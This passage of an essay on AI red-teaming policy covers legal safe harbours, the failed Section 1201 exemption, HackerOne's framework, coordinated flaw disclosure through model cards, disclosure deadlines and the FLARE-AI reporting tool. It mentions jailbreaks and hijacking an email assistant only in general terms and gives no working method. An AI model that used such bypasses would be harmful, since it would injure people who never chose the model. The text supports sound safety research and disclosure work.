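No company can promise immunity from prosecution. This is a particular problem with image generators, because some pictures are illegal to possess, even as evidence of a failure. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on reports involving sexual abuse of children. Their own form screens for such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Even well-meaning testers should leave this subject to organisations legally permitted to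 handle it.

### What companies and governments have granted

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. It added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the boundaries were still unclear. The word "academic" may exclude artists. OpenAI also invites hackers acting in good faith to report weaknesses and pays bounties for their reports.

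Researchers in the United States asked for an exemption from Section 1201 to study AI's "trustworthiness", including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. NTIA, a government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported allowing such research.

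The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. She reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

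The denial of the exemption matters less than it might seem, because an exemption only helps people whose work would otherwise violate the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the final rule for clarifying that the usual techniques of this research don't violate Section 1201. That removes much of the worry about Section 1201, but companies can still sue under other laws or close testers' accounts, which is the problem testers have reported most.

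The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research under the computer-fraud law. Companies can still sue, however, and showing that a chatbot is biased may not count as security research. HackerOne (2026) has tried to fill this gap with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of permissions and legal protections published in January. CyberScoop reports that the framework is meant for companies to offer to people who study AI flaws, including unintended behaviour, so it protects a tester only if the company has adopted it. HackerOne also sells bug-bounty services to such companies, which gives it a good reason to persuade them to adopt it but perhaps less reason to demand terms they would dislike.

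### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Legal protection lets people test a model, but somebody still has to deal with what they find. In software security, this is usually done through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. Cattell and colleagues proposed a version for AI, which was tried out in the 2024 DEF CON bounty.

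It begins with a fuller model card. The developer states the system's intent, with measurable claims where possible, and its scope, including known problems the developer doesn't expect to solve within a year. One of their examples is an image generator intended to show people in various careers at the same demographic rates as the US population. Someone who found that it drew almost no female surgeons could then report that it fails to meet its stated intent. Without that statement, the developer might dismiss the complaint as a matter of taste.

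A reporter submits the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the examples support the argument, then whether the behaviour falls outside the card. If the developer rejects the report and the reporter appeals, an independent panel can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter, for instance to check whether the examples were unrepresentative. After a report succeeds, the system keeps the examples and reruns them regularly, because a flaw that disappears from one version can come back in the next.

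A developer could try to avoid all this by promising almost nothing in its model card. Cattell and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which a use would come within the card's scope once enough people use the model that way, whether or not the developer had planned it. They don't specify the threshold, and a developer that holds the only usage figures would have an interest in setting it high.

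"AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", the chapter on this subject in the DEF CON Franklin almanack, argues that many clever hacks have not made AI systems secure, and that companies should first decide what a system is supposed to do. Cattell writes there that nobody can make a model unbreakable, so the aim should be to make each break "expensive and short lived". He compares AI with medical devices, for which US regulators ask for fairly general efforts before release but set detailed requirements for handling reports afterwards.

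The title goes further than the chapter, which still recommends red-team attacks as one part of testing. Cattell also helped design the system he recommends, although the warnings from the 2024 bounty give his preference some support.

### When to publish

Shostack, who wrote the almanack's appendix on disclosure, isn't sure that the software rule carries over to AI. If a hacker publishes a flaw in Windows Server, every company that runs it is at risk until Microsoft releases a fix. If someone publishes a way to make a chatbot say something embarrassing, often only the organisation that runs the chatbot has a problem, so the person who found it has much less reason to keep quiet.

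He is right about embarrassing answers, but a bypass can also hurt other people. If it lets users make sexual pictures of their neighbours, or lets a stranger take over an assistant that reads someone's email, the victims may never have heard of the model. Testers should ask who would suffer if many people copied the method.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Shostack describes a researcher who found that a large insurer's website displayed full social security numbers by default. The researcher told the insurer and the state regulator, but months later the problem still wasn't fixed. Going to the press might force the insurer to act, but would also show thieves where to look. A publication deadline, such as 90 days, gives the company a reason to hurry but doesn't remove this dilemma. In 2023, Google researchers told OpenAI privately about an attack on ChatGPT and published it only after 90 days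 had passed.

A disclosure deadline works best when one company can fix the whole problem. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' chatbots and the tester tells only one, which blocks it within a month. If the tester publishes after 90 days, the other two get no warning. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when their models could plausibly share a weakness. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a central body that would route reports to whoever needs them. Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama models.

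Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets people fill in one form, with as few as six required answers, and send the report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations but haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which reduces this risk, but each extra recipient holds another copy that could leak.

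Some weaknesses may remain after any disclosure deadline, because a developer may have to retrain a model to remove them, and copies of an open model remain on people's computers. In such cases a tester can publish the kind of failure, the model version and the success rate, but withhold the input that caused it. Readers then have to trust the result unless someone independent, such as the panel that Cattell and colleagues propose, has repeated the test in private.

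Much of what artists find needs no such precautions. Nobody could use the painter's "intimacy" collage, a report of a blocked sphinx or a blurred image of noise to get a forbidden picture. A company that asked an artist to keep quiet about these for 90 days would mostly be protecting its reputation.
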